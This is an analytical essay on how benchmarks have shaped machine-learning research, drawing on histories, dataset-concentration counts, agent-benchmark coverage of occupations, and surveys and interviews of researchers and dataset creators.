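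Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety. They attribute it to both the incentives of benchmarking and the resources that large networks need. After 2012, researchers found that bigger networks and bigger datasets reliably raised benchmark scores. This favoured companies such as Google and Facebook, which had the data and computers but little commercial reason to explore riskier ideas. In 2022, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

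A principal scientist at Apple gave Koch and Peterson much the same reasoning as the labs in the invented example. The scientist said that adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody could predict when an intellectual breakthrough would come.

Dotan and Milli add that a winning method can change how all models are tested. They argue that ImageNet led researchers to adopt deep learning and also to judge all models under the conditions that suit it best, with plenty of data and computing power. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that the computation used to train leading models doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Companies then wrote free software for neural networks, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which made neural networks easier to build than other kinds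 of model.

They also argue that choosing a standard of success is partly a political decision. Tests that reward large amounts of data and computing power favour organisations that have both. These tests also encourage developers to collect more data, which works against privacy, and to use more energy. A small hospital might prefer a slightly less accurate model whose decisions its doctors could follow, but an accuracy table doesn't measure how easy those decisions are to understand.

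Researchers argued publicly about these standards in 2017. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting an award at the NeurIPS conference, compared deep learning to alchemy because people could make it work without understanding why. LeCun replied that rejecting methods that work better because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His reply is persuasive for users who need only accuracy, but not for the hospital, which has other reasons to choose a different model.

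### Whether the dataset or the hardware made the difference

Hooker offers an explanation of the same history that depends much less on benchmarks. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the parts of a modern neural network, including backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's numbers after a mistake. They lacked machines that could run large networks. Most specialised AI computers of the time suited programs based on logic, as did LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn.

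In the invented example, any paper on method B would close a tenth of the gap, no matter when it was written. If Hooker is right, that is too optimistic. Another hundred papers on neural networks in the 1990s might have achieved little until graphics cards were ready. Researchers who ignored benchmarks would have faced the same hardware limit.

The effects of hardware and benchmarks are harder to separate after 2012, because chip makers began designing for the type of model that had won. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is profitable only if it is used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have commercial users. Capsule networks show the effect. Researchers proposed them in 2017 to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks, such as trouble with rotated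 objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the graphics cards and specialised chips that standard networks use. A team that wanted to try them on a large benchmark would have to accept slow training or write a lot of new low-level software.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same warning to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. If companies build hardware around transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run but has no efficient hardware yet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is less fatalistic and recommends that researchers write algorithms for upcoming hardware, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

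### Ideas that become useful later

Lotfi and colleagues discuss ideas whose value nobody can measure yet. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the middle ear. Graphics cards were likewise designed for another purpose before they became important in machine learning. A trait or an idea can have a second use only if it survives until it is needed. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax", because researchers find it harder to publish, fund and build careers on work that doesn't raise a current score.

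Lotfi and colleagues discuss, as one case, the competition between neural networks and support vector machines in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They argue that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers reasonably moved to them and away from neural networks, which later became the basis of the field.

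The surviving scores don't fit this account well. In February 1999, neural networks held the top places on the MNIST leaderboard, ahead of the best support vector machine, although training on distorted copies of the images had helped them. Koch and Peterson give other reasons for the change. Neural networks were slow to train and needed a lot of tuning, and nobody could guarantee that training would find the best solution. Support vector machines had an attractive mathematical theory. So researchers may have left neural networks partly because they cared about things other than accuracy, whereas critics of benchmarks usually complain that researchers care too much about accuracy.

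Machine translation is a better case. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a neural approach in 1997, but systems based on statistics about words and phrases stayed ahead until about 2014. Meanwhile, engineers built their tools and training data around the statistical systems. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a new approach may have to wait until it can win almost at its first attempt. They don't claim that benchmarks prevented neural translation, and they acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed its success. Their argument is plausible, but they don't estimate how much of the 17-year wait was due to benchmarks and how much to slow computers and scarce data.

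Translation research later produced attention, a technique that lets a network weigh different parts of a sentence as it translates each word. Attention led to the transformer, and then to AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes and whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lotfi and colleagues present this as a benefit of keeping linguists and other unusual communities within AI. But DARPA had set up benchmarks for translation, among other tasks, so attention was developed in a field that already ranked systems by score.

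They also discuss the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to make better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. This shows that a valuable idea can look weak at first, but it is also an example of the field accepting such an idea.

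Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare the situation to conservation, where most people accept that preserving variety is worthwhile even though biologists can't say which extinct species would have turned out to be essential. The comparison is only partly convincing, because neglected ideas, unlike extinct species, can be recovered from old papers. Researchers did return to neural networks after long periods of neglect. Expertise is easier to lose, though, and a method can't improve much if nobody learns how to use it.

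They think the harm will be greater as researchers turn from making AI capable to making it safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. People can check whether a photograph contains a bird, but they still disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned, so an early benchmark might lead everyone to optimise the wrong thing. They propose that conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for benchmark results, and that funders protect exploratory work for a limited time. They would keep benchmarks, but not as the main way of choosing which research survives.

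### The case for benchmarks

David Donoho, the statistician who described the Common Task Framework, made the positive case in a 2024 essay, *Data science at the singularity*. Lotfi and colleagues summarise his argument as being that shared data, shared code and competitive challenges produce "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers can repeat a rival's result, change one part and compare the new score with the old one, without negotiating for data or guessing how the rival's program worked. An outsider with an unusual method gets the same advantages. The Toronto team, for example, did not have to collect a million photographs or persuade its competitors to accept a new test.

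Recht, who had given the alchemy speech, replied that machine learning works like an enormous genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". A genetic algorithm makes many variations on its current solutions, keeps the best and repeats. Hill climbing means only taking steps that improve the result. It quickly finds the best solution nearby, but it can't reach a better one if that requires getting worse results first, as in the six losing papers on method B in the invented example.

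Benchmarks have a better historical record than this comparison suggests. Hidden Markov models, AlexNet and neural translation all started outside the mainstream and became dominant after winning on shared tests. Three people at a university built AlexNet using a type of model that had been out of favour for about a decade, and most of their competitors switched to the same type within a year. The rival schools of early AI had no shared tests to settle their disputes. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks, including the ethical ones, but calls their success in driving progress an "undeniable fact" and ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution".

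Lotfi and colleagues answer that a contest can only choose among methods that already exist. Neural networks were available in 2012 because Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others had kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. This is a fair point, and it limits how much credit benchmarks deserve. But these researchers had benchmarks too, and neural networks could show good results on LeCun's MNIST leaderboard even when they were unfashionable. The defence of benchmarks is therefore strongest for methods that are nearly ready to win, and weaker for an idea that needs another ten years of work and has no good scores in the meantime.

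### Why one history can't settle the question

It is hard to tell how much ImageNet itself mattered, because researchers got a huge labelled dataset, affordable graphics cards, better training techniques and rich corporate sponsors within a few years of one another. This happened only once in machine learning, so we would need to compare it with a similar field that had the same hardware, techniques and funding but a different benchmark.

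Researchers in image recognition and machine translation used different datasets, but both groups turned to neural networks between 2012 and 2014. Koch and Peterson also mention parallel progress on other image datasets. This makes it somewhat less likely that ImageNet alone decided the outcome, and more likely that the hardware would have made neural networks the leading approach sooner or later. But researchers in all these areas ranked models by their scores, so the comparison can't show what they would have chosen if they had given more weight to energy use or to understanding how a model works.

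The critics' examples are also selective, because every neglected idea they discuss eventually succeeded. Few people would have heard of these ideas otherwise. An idea that never succeeded may have been bad or may have needed more research, and the record looks the same either way. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge. Experiments with another dataset can only compare the models in their current state, after years of work on some and very little on others.

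## Counts of papers and tasks: how concentrated benchmark use is

AI research has produced tens of thousands of papers, and most of them name the datasets they used. Researchers can therefore measure which datasets a field relies on and whether that reliance is growing. A typical study collects papers, records the datasets each one uses and calculates how unevenly use is spread across them. Other studies sort papers by topic, or sort test questions by the kind of work they involve.

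### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. For n datasets with x₁, x₂, … xₙ uses, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. Suppose papers on some task use four datasets 100 times in total, with 70 uses of one and 10 of each of the others. The popular dataset differs from each of the other three by 60, and those three don't differ from one another, so the differences add up to 180, or 360 when each pair counts twice. Dividing 360 by 2 × 4 × 100 gives 0.45. With only four datasets, the formula can't reach 1, so researchers multiply the result by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, and get 0.60.

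Here are some other invented cases, with the same correction:

| Uses of each dataset | Share of the most popular | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25% | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 0.60 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 0.96 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 67% | 0.77 |

The last row adds four new datasets, each with a single user. The most-used dataset's share falls slightly, but the Gini rises from 0.60 to 0.77. A rising Gini can therefore mean that researchers are concentrating on one dataset, or that people are releasing new datasets that hardly anyone adopts.

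### Which datasets researchers use

The best-known count is in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). It used data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software linked papers to the datasets they used. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets. By a conservative count, 3,760 of them had fewer than five papers each, while eight, including MNIST and ImageNet, had more than 500 uses.

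Koch and colleagues grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each of the 133 largest tasks in each year from 2015 to 2020. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, the same as in the 70-10-10-10 example. Using a statistical model that adjusted for each task's size and age, they estimated that the Gini rose by 0.113 over the period. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the most-used dataset from about 62 of the 100 uses to 70.

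They describe this as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", which the Gini can't show. Their model adjusted for the number of papers on each task but not the number of datasets, and they report that researchers kept creating new datasets that got little use. Those datasets could account for some of the rise in the Gini. The same trend appeared in a second measure, evenness, but adding many barely used datasets lowers that too. The evidence that use is very unequal is much stronger than the evidence that researchers are abandoning smaller datasets.

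Concentration rose more slowly in language processing than elsewhere, and in some versions of the model the direction of the trend changed. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Koch and colleagues included all 269 broad tasks instead of the largest 133. They suggest that the rise may have been slower because language researchers form larger and more coherent groups, or because text is easier to collect and label than images.

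### Borrowed datasets and their makers

Researchers often test a model on data that someone collected for a different task. Koch and colleagues measured how much of each task's dataset use was of this borrowed kind, and what share of its datasets people had created for the task itself. These are the figures for the median task in each group:

| Group of tasks | Use that goes to borrowed datasets | Datasets created for the task |
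|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In the median task, most of the available datasets were made for that task, but researchers mostly use ones borrowed from other tasks. Image generation is an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers tested models on data designed for generating images. Many used ImageNet, which was built to test whether programs could recognise and locate objects. Borrowing saves money and makes results comparable across tasks, and Koch and colleagues don't regard it as a fault in itself. But a dataset good enough for one purpose may leave out things that matter for another. Koch and colleagues had too little data to tell whether borrowing was becoming more common.

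They also traced 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers to the institutions that introduced the datasets. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of the uses. In a looser count of 78,289 uses, nine institutions accounted for more than half, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. Each dataset was assigned to the institution of its paper's last author, so a single widely used dataset could put an institution on the list. Princeton and AT&T are presumably there because of ImageNet and MNIST.

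Face recognition researchers relied on just eight main datasets. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of these, which made up about a third of the uses. The makers of one of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew it after a dispute over privacy. Koch and colleagues argue that such funders can shape what a field works on, but say proving this was beyond the scope of their study.

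### How benchmarks start and die out

Most benchmarks never become a standard. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used the same website to follow 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time.

Ott and colleagues sorted the language benchmarks for each year into those that were new, those with a new record, those without a new record and those with no further results. Researchers created language benchmarks fastest between 2015 and 2018. From 2019, many had no new records, some because they were saturated and others because people had lost interest. The number of apparently abandoned benchmarks was highest in 2021, but the data ended soon afterwards, so some of these may have had new results later.

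Popularity was very uneven even among datasets of the same age. Of the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% had as many papers as all the rest combined. Across datasets of all ages, the top 10% had as many as the rest, probably in part because older datasets have had longer to gain users.

To find out what made a dataset popular, Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few people used. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets came from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also tended to cover more tasks. Launching a dataset in a competition made no clear difference, which is surprising given how much the DARPA and ImageNet contests helped popularize their datasets. With only 40 datasets, the comparison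 can't separate these causes. A prestigious lab may attract users by its name, or it may have the money to build a better dataset and run a leaderboard.

### What the website missed

Both studies depend on how complete Papers With Code was. Koch and colleagues checked 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences and found 58.9% of them on the site. Those papers had 89.3% of the citations, so most of the missing ones had little influence. But coverage rose from 38.9% for 2015 papers to 68.8% for 2020 papers. The later years therefore included more obscure papers, which could have affected the trend in either direction.

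A paper could be listed on the site without its results. Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited one of 20 sampled datasets and found that 14 reported a new record. Scaling up from those 14, they estimated that the site had captured about a third of all record results. With so few papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The site's software could also link a paper to a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several times, so some recorded "uses" are doubtful.

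Nobody can simply extend these counts to the present, because Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a would-be successor. The old data is still public.

Newer counts suggest that the most-used benchmarks do change. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, and that use of three tests for language models, MATH, MMLU and GSM8K, has risen sharply since 2023. Papers that introduce datasets or benchmarks rose from 10% of its sample in 2022 to 18% in 2025. In medicine, *InclusionMed* (2026) lists 388 benchmarks released since May 2023, 370 of them in 2025 or 2026. US institutions led 37% of these and Chinese institutions 32%, so the makers are no longer mainly Western, but 88% of the benchmarks include English.

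### Whether research topics narrowed

A field could use many datasets and still pursue few ideas, so some researchers count topics instead. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, searched 1.84 million preprints for papers on AI. They used a program to form topics from words that tended to appear in the same abstracts, and had 557 topics after removing vague ones.

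One of their measures of diversity was balance, meaning how evenly the papers are spread over topics. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also takes account of how different the topics are:

diversity = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. A field split between two closely related topics scores lower than one split between two unrelated topics. A third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, uses only the distances, so a handful of unusual papers can keep it high.

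The first two measures rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third generally rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues mostly saw the same rise and plateau, with some declines at the end, when they repeated the analysis with other ways of finding AI papers and sorting topics.

Topics became more diverse during deep learning's first five years of success, which suggests that it didn't narrow the field as soon as it won the ImageNet contest. But many of these topics are applications, while Koch and Peterson's publication rates concern methods. Researchers who use neural networks for both medical scans and translation add to the diversity of topics while using the same kind of model.

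Klinger and colleagues also compared repeated samples of 1,000 company papers with samples of 1,000 other papers, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies specialised in subjects such as advertising and graphics chips, while academics did relatively more on health, law and ethics. But in a comparison of 188 organisations that allowed for how much each one published, only five of the 18 estimates for companies were clearly different from zero, all five towards less diversity. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so being a leading lab may matter as much as being a company.

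Counts that include language models show more concentration. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that by 2025 language models had overtaken the previous leading topics at three major machine learning conferences. At NeurIPS, the largest, older subjects such as optimisation lost share but still had many papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike in topic as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics have hardly changed. Neither result shows that benchmarks caused the concentration, because a technology that suddenly works well would also attract researchers.

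### What influential papers say they value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers justify their work. They marked every value presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Two people marked 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves room for judgement.

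Birhane and colleagues found that performance was the most common value in the papers they reviewed, appearing in 87% of them according to an early version of the study. Few of the papers paid much attention to social needs or possible harms. They also found that influential papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

This is only indirect evidence that researchers work mainly for better scores. Researchers write what they expect reviewers to reward, which may differ from their reasons for choosing the project. Papers that beat a record may also attract more citations, so a sample of highly cited papers could overstate how much researchers in the whole field care about performance.

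### AI agents and the work people do

The choice of test tasks matters more as developers build AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs such as fixing a program or filling in forms on a website. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs.

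They used a language model to match each task to every field of work it involved. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added almost no new kinds of work, which usually took about 300 tasks. This left 10,288 tasks. Most of them matched more than one field, so there were 19,179 matches in total. The newsletter article *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* gives the numbers for three of the fields:

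| Field of work | Matches | Share of matches | US workers | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 45% | 5.2 million | $564 billion |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 17% | 18.2 million | $870 billion |
| Management | 676 | 3.5% | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion |

Management has more than twice as many workers as computing but less than a tenth as many matches. Wang and colleagues put management's share even lower, at 1.4%, which doesn't agree with the 676 matches. They give 0.3% for legal work and 0.7% for architecture and engineering. People in all three fields do most of their work on computers (88% in management, by Wang and colleagues' estimate), so physical labour can't explain the gap.

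They put computing's share of US employment at 7.6%. That is hard to reconcile with 5.2 million workers, who would hold only about 3% of the country's roughly 155 million jobs. The 7.6% may refer to digital work alone. Programming is heavily over-represented on either figure.

The size of the imbalance is less certain, because it depends on how Wang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and sampled their tasks. Three of the 43 benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and each contributed 300 tasks. WorkArena, a test of using office software, contributed 300 of its 16,833 tasks. The 45% is therefore closer to an average across benchmarks than to a share of all 72,342 tasks. The matching seems reasonably reliable, since human checkers agreed with the model about 90% of the time. They disagreed about tasks such as building a music recommendation system, which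 could count as media work or as programming.

Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Those shares are not small for this study, which divides all employment among 41 skills, an average of 2.4% each. The skills that benchmarks neglect are better evidence of concentration. Very few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require it, and some skills, such as motivating subordinates, have no tasks.

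Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of the pattern. A benchmark designer can check a computer program by running it, but may need months to find out whether a manager made a good decision. Ott and colleagues had found a similar gap in medicine, where clinicians most wanted help with documentation and administration, but no benchmark covered either. Broader tests are possible, since OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work than any other benchmark in the comparison, even though it has only 220 tasks.

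### Coordination, imitation and cause

Concentration can be useful because teams need shared data to compare their results. Good datasets are also expensive, and some need medical records or recordings from self-driving cars that few organisations have. Koch and colleagues accept that a field needs some concentration to establish whether a benchmark is good.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored each language-model benchmark by its citations and its popularity with programmers, then divided the score among the institutions behind it. The top three institutions held nearly half of the total, and the first alone held 31%. By comparison, the most prolific maker of models had produced about 17% of them. Cebrian and colleagues found no clear trend in concentration over time. They argue that a few shared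 tests are especially valuable when so many organisations are building models.

Their figures are rough. They give a Gini of 0.89 for this influence, but a table of checks in the same paper starts from 0.675. They also used a language model to identify many of the authors' employers. They measured only concentration, not whether it made research easier to compare or repeat.

They also ran a simulation in which each new researcher either creates a benchmark or picks an existing one, with a strong preference for popular ones. When nobody created new benchmarks, a single benchmark came to dominate, even though it was no better than the rest. A benchmark's popularity is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because researchers may be copying one another. In the simulation, even a low rate of new benchmarks broke up the concentration. In practice, the number of benchmarks has grown quickly,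 but a few institutions have kept most of the influence. Koch and colleagues likewise doubt that making more datasets would be enough, and recommend funding less wealthy institutions to make good ones.

Counts are weakest as evidence of whether benchmarks direct research or follow it. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which software development made up nearly half of what agents did through its public programming interface. That is close to programming's 45% share of the benchmark matches. Developers may have built agents that are good at programming because this raised their benchmark scores, and customers then used them for programming. Or customers may have wanted programming agents first, and benchmark designers responded. Programming may also lead in both because code is easy to check, which helps people who train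 and use agents as much as those who test them.

Data from a single point in time fit all of these explanations. Knowing whether the benchmarks or the investment came first in each field would help distinguish them. A better test would be to introduce a good benchmark for a neglected field, such as legal work, and see whether agents there improve faster than in similar fields without one.

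## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say benchmarks do to their work

Several groups have asked researchers, mostly in language processing, why they use particular benchmarks and what they think of them. Most did so between 2022 and 2024.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people working on natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. The reported results cover only people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. This left 327 respondents, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified.

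Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. They had no neutral option, but they could say that a question was badly posed or that they knew too little to answer. One statement was that the field "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks", and 88% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed.

Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Their average guess was 65%, 23 points below the actual share. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers greatly overestimate their field's belief in the usefulness of benchmarks.

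That goes beyond the survey question, because someone can find benchmarks useful and still think the field spends too much effort on them. Part of the gap may also come from how guesses were counted. A guess in the top range counted as 90%, so nearly every wrong guess lowered the average. Respondents' guesses were also too close to an even split on other questions where opinion was lopsided. They guessed that 53% wanted more use of ideas from other disciplines, when 82% did. They also guessed that 47% thought bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did.

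With this many respondents, the margin of error from chance on the 88% is less than four points either way. Self-selection is a bigger concern. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. About 27% worked on datasets and evaluation, and may have thought more about the faults of benchmarks than most. Still, if only half the field agreed with the statement, people who agreed must have been about seven times as likely to respond as everyone else. The exact figure is doubtful, but a majority of the field probably agreed.

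### What reviewers reward

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 about how the field had changed during their careers. Many still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient.

The interviewees described a cycle. After an important paper, researchers rush to try the new method on every available task. Once the easy gains are gone, they study the method's flaws or look for a different one. Most interviewees thought little of the work done in the rush, calling it obvious and likely to succeed, but it can greatly help a career. One joked that you could find their own papers of this kind by sorting their publications from most to least cited. Some had done such work early on as a hedge against riskier projects. A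 mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "just push numbers" and said, "I'll let the grad students do that. I want to do interesting stuff."

According to these interviewees, a better benchmark score is the only kind of result that reviewers accept without further justification. One said that a typical paper has to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table", meaning the best score. The same interviewee thought that anyone who tried to break with the dominant approach would get bad reviews. He or she also recalled that DARPA began demanding yearly metrics after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001.

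Other researchers welcomed the change. One said that comparing results on benchmarks had brought people together and helped the field advance, and some argued that measuring performance had let researchers drop elegant techniques that didn't work well.

Dataset creators describe similar pressure. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 of them between July and September 2022, including creators of GLUE, a popular set of language tests. Interviewees said that reviewers expect a new model to be tested on the same benchmarks as the previous best model, even if those benchmarks are outdated or flawed. When authors can choose, they tend to pick tests that suit their model. "People like an easier problem that is more publishable," said Zamir, a creator of the computer vision datasets UCF101 and Taskonomy. Zamir also thought that admitting a paper's limitations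 led to more rejections, because reviewers copied the limitations into their reviews.

### The low standing of data work

On most benchmarks, a team can raise its score by improving its model but not by correcting the test data. Researchers therefore have little reason to work on the data, even though a product may depend on it.

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on AI for high-stakes uses such as detecting cancer and allocating loans. They call data "the most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI", and describe "data cascades", in which early problems with data compound as a project goes on. These were practical projects, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the neglect is due to benchmarks. Data work might have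 low status anyway, because it is slow and often tedious.

Orr and Crawford's interviewees mostly worked in very small teams, with too little time and money. A creator of IKEA Assembly, a dataset for recognising people's actions, said the team had wanted a balance of men and women. But they were short of time and didn't want to throw away recordings, so they released a dataset with too many men.

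The status of dataset work may be rising. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees agreed that language researchers used to undervalue it, but they said it was gaining respect, and one called dataset curation "valorized". This fits the recent rise in the share of papers that introduce datasets or benchmarks.

### How people choose a model to use

Orr and Kang (2024) argue in *AI as a Sport* that machine learning has come to resemble a sport, in which people compete for recognition under standard rules. They rely on three historical cases instead of interviews: Highleyman's hand-printed characters, DARPA's contests and the Netflix Prize. Someone who wants to use a model may care about things the benchmark leaves out. Netflix never used the winning entry, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. By then the company had also started streaming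 films and could see what customers watched, so it had less need to predict their ratings.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but only the researchers generally treated a better score as a success in itself. One PhD student said, "The goal in academia is to just push the number higher."

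Product teams might reject a model because of a bad benchmark score, but they rarely approved one on a good score alone. One software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. A research scientist got nervous when colleagues said a score made a model ready to launch, since nobody can know in advance how people will use it. An engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person's health from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

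Many interviewees therefore built their own tests or had people try out the model. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions poorly predicted how models performed in clinical settings. One company's chief technology officer said its staff checked results by hand because the improvements they wanted were too subtle for an automatic score to capture.

Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, recommendations and social media, and most were specialists. Customers who can't run their own tests may rely more on published scores than specialists do.

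### What AI companies advertise

It is harder to learn how AI companies choose their benchmarks. Orr and Crawford found that private-sector employees were generally reluctant to give interviews, and most of their participants worked at universities and non-profit organisations.

Product announcements offer some indirect evidence. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers, most of them companies, highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed.

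Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of programming, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparisons.

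Some of this variety is expected, because the models included image, audio and video generators, which need different tests. But no reviewer makes a company report the usual benchmarks, so it can leave out an unflattering one more easily than an academic can.

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop companies from mentioning it. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, came after a July 2025 review disputed many of its chemistry and biology answers. The exam came out early that year, so that share is roughly what we would expect if the review had made no difference.

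We can't tell from these announcements which benchmarks companies train towards. A company might work hard on a test and never mention it because the result was poor, or advertise a good score on a test that played no part in development. Baack and colleagues think the highlighted benchmarks are unlikely to reflect all the tests companies run internally.

### Why people follow a practice they criticise

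Michael and colleagues asked respondents about the whole field, not their own work, so some of the 88% may have been complaining about other researchers. But the interviews include researchers who tried to raise benchmark scores themselves despite having a low opinion of the practice. Their behavior makes sense if we look at each choice separately.

Suppose a PhD student has time for one more paper before applying for jobs. A paper with a record score has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a paper about why models fail has a 25% chance (the numbers are invented). The student thinks the second paper would be 1.5 times as valuable. Its expected value is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, compared with 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 for the first, so the student writes the first. The second would be the better choice only if its chance of acceptance were above one in three.

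One student can't change those odds, but reviewers could if enough of them acted together, and many of them presumably share the complaint. However, a reviewer with many papers to read can check a record score in a minute, while judging whether an explanation is important takes much longer. Companies face a similar problem if their rivals advertise scores, because customers may take silence as a sign of a bad result. Tenured professors risk less by ignoring the odds, which fits the remark about leaving the numbers to graduate students.

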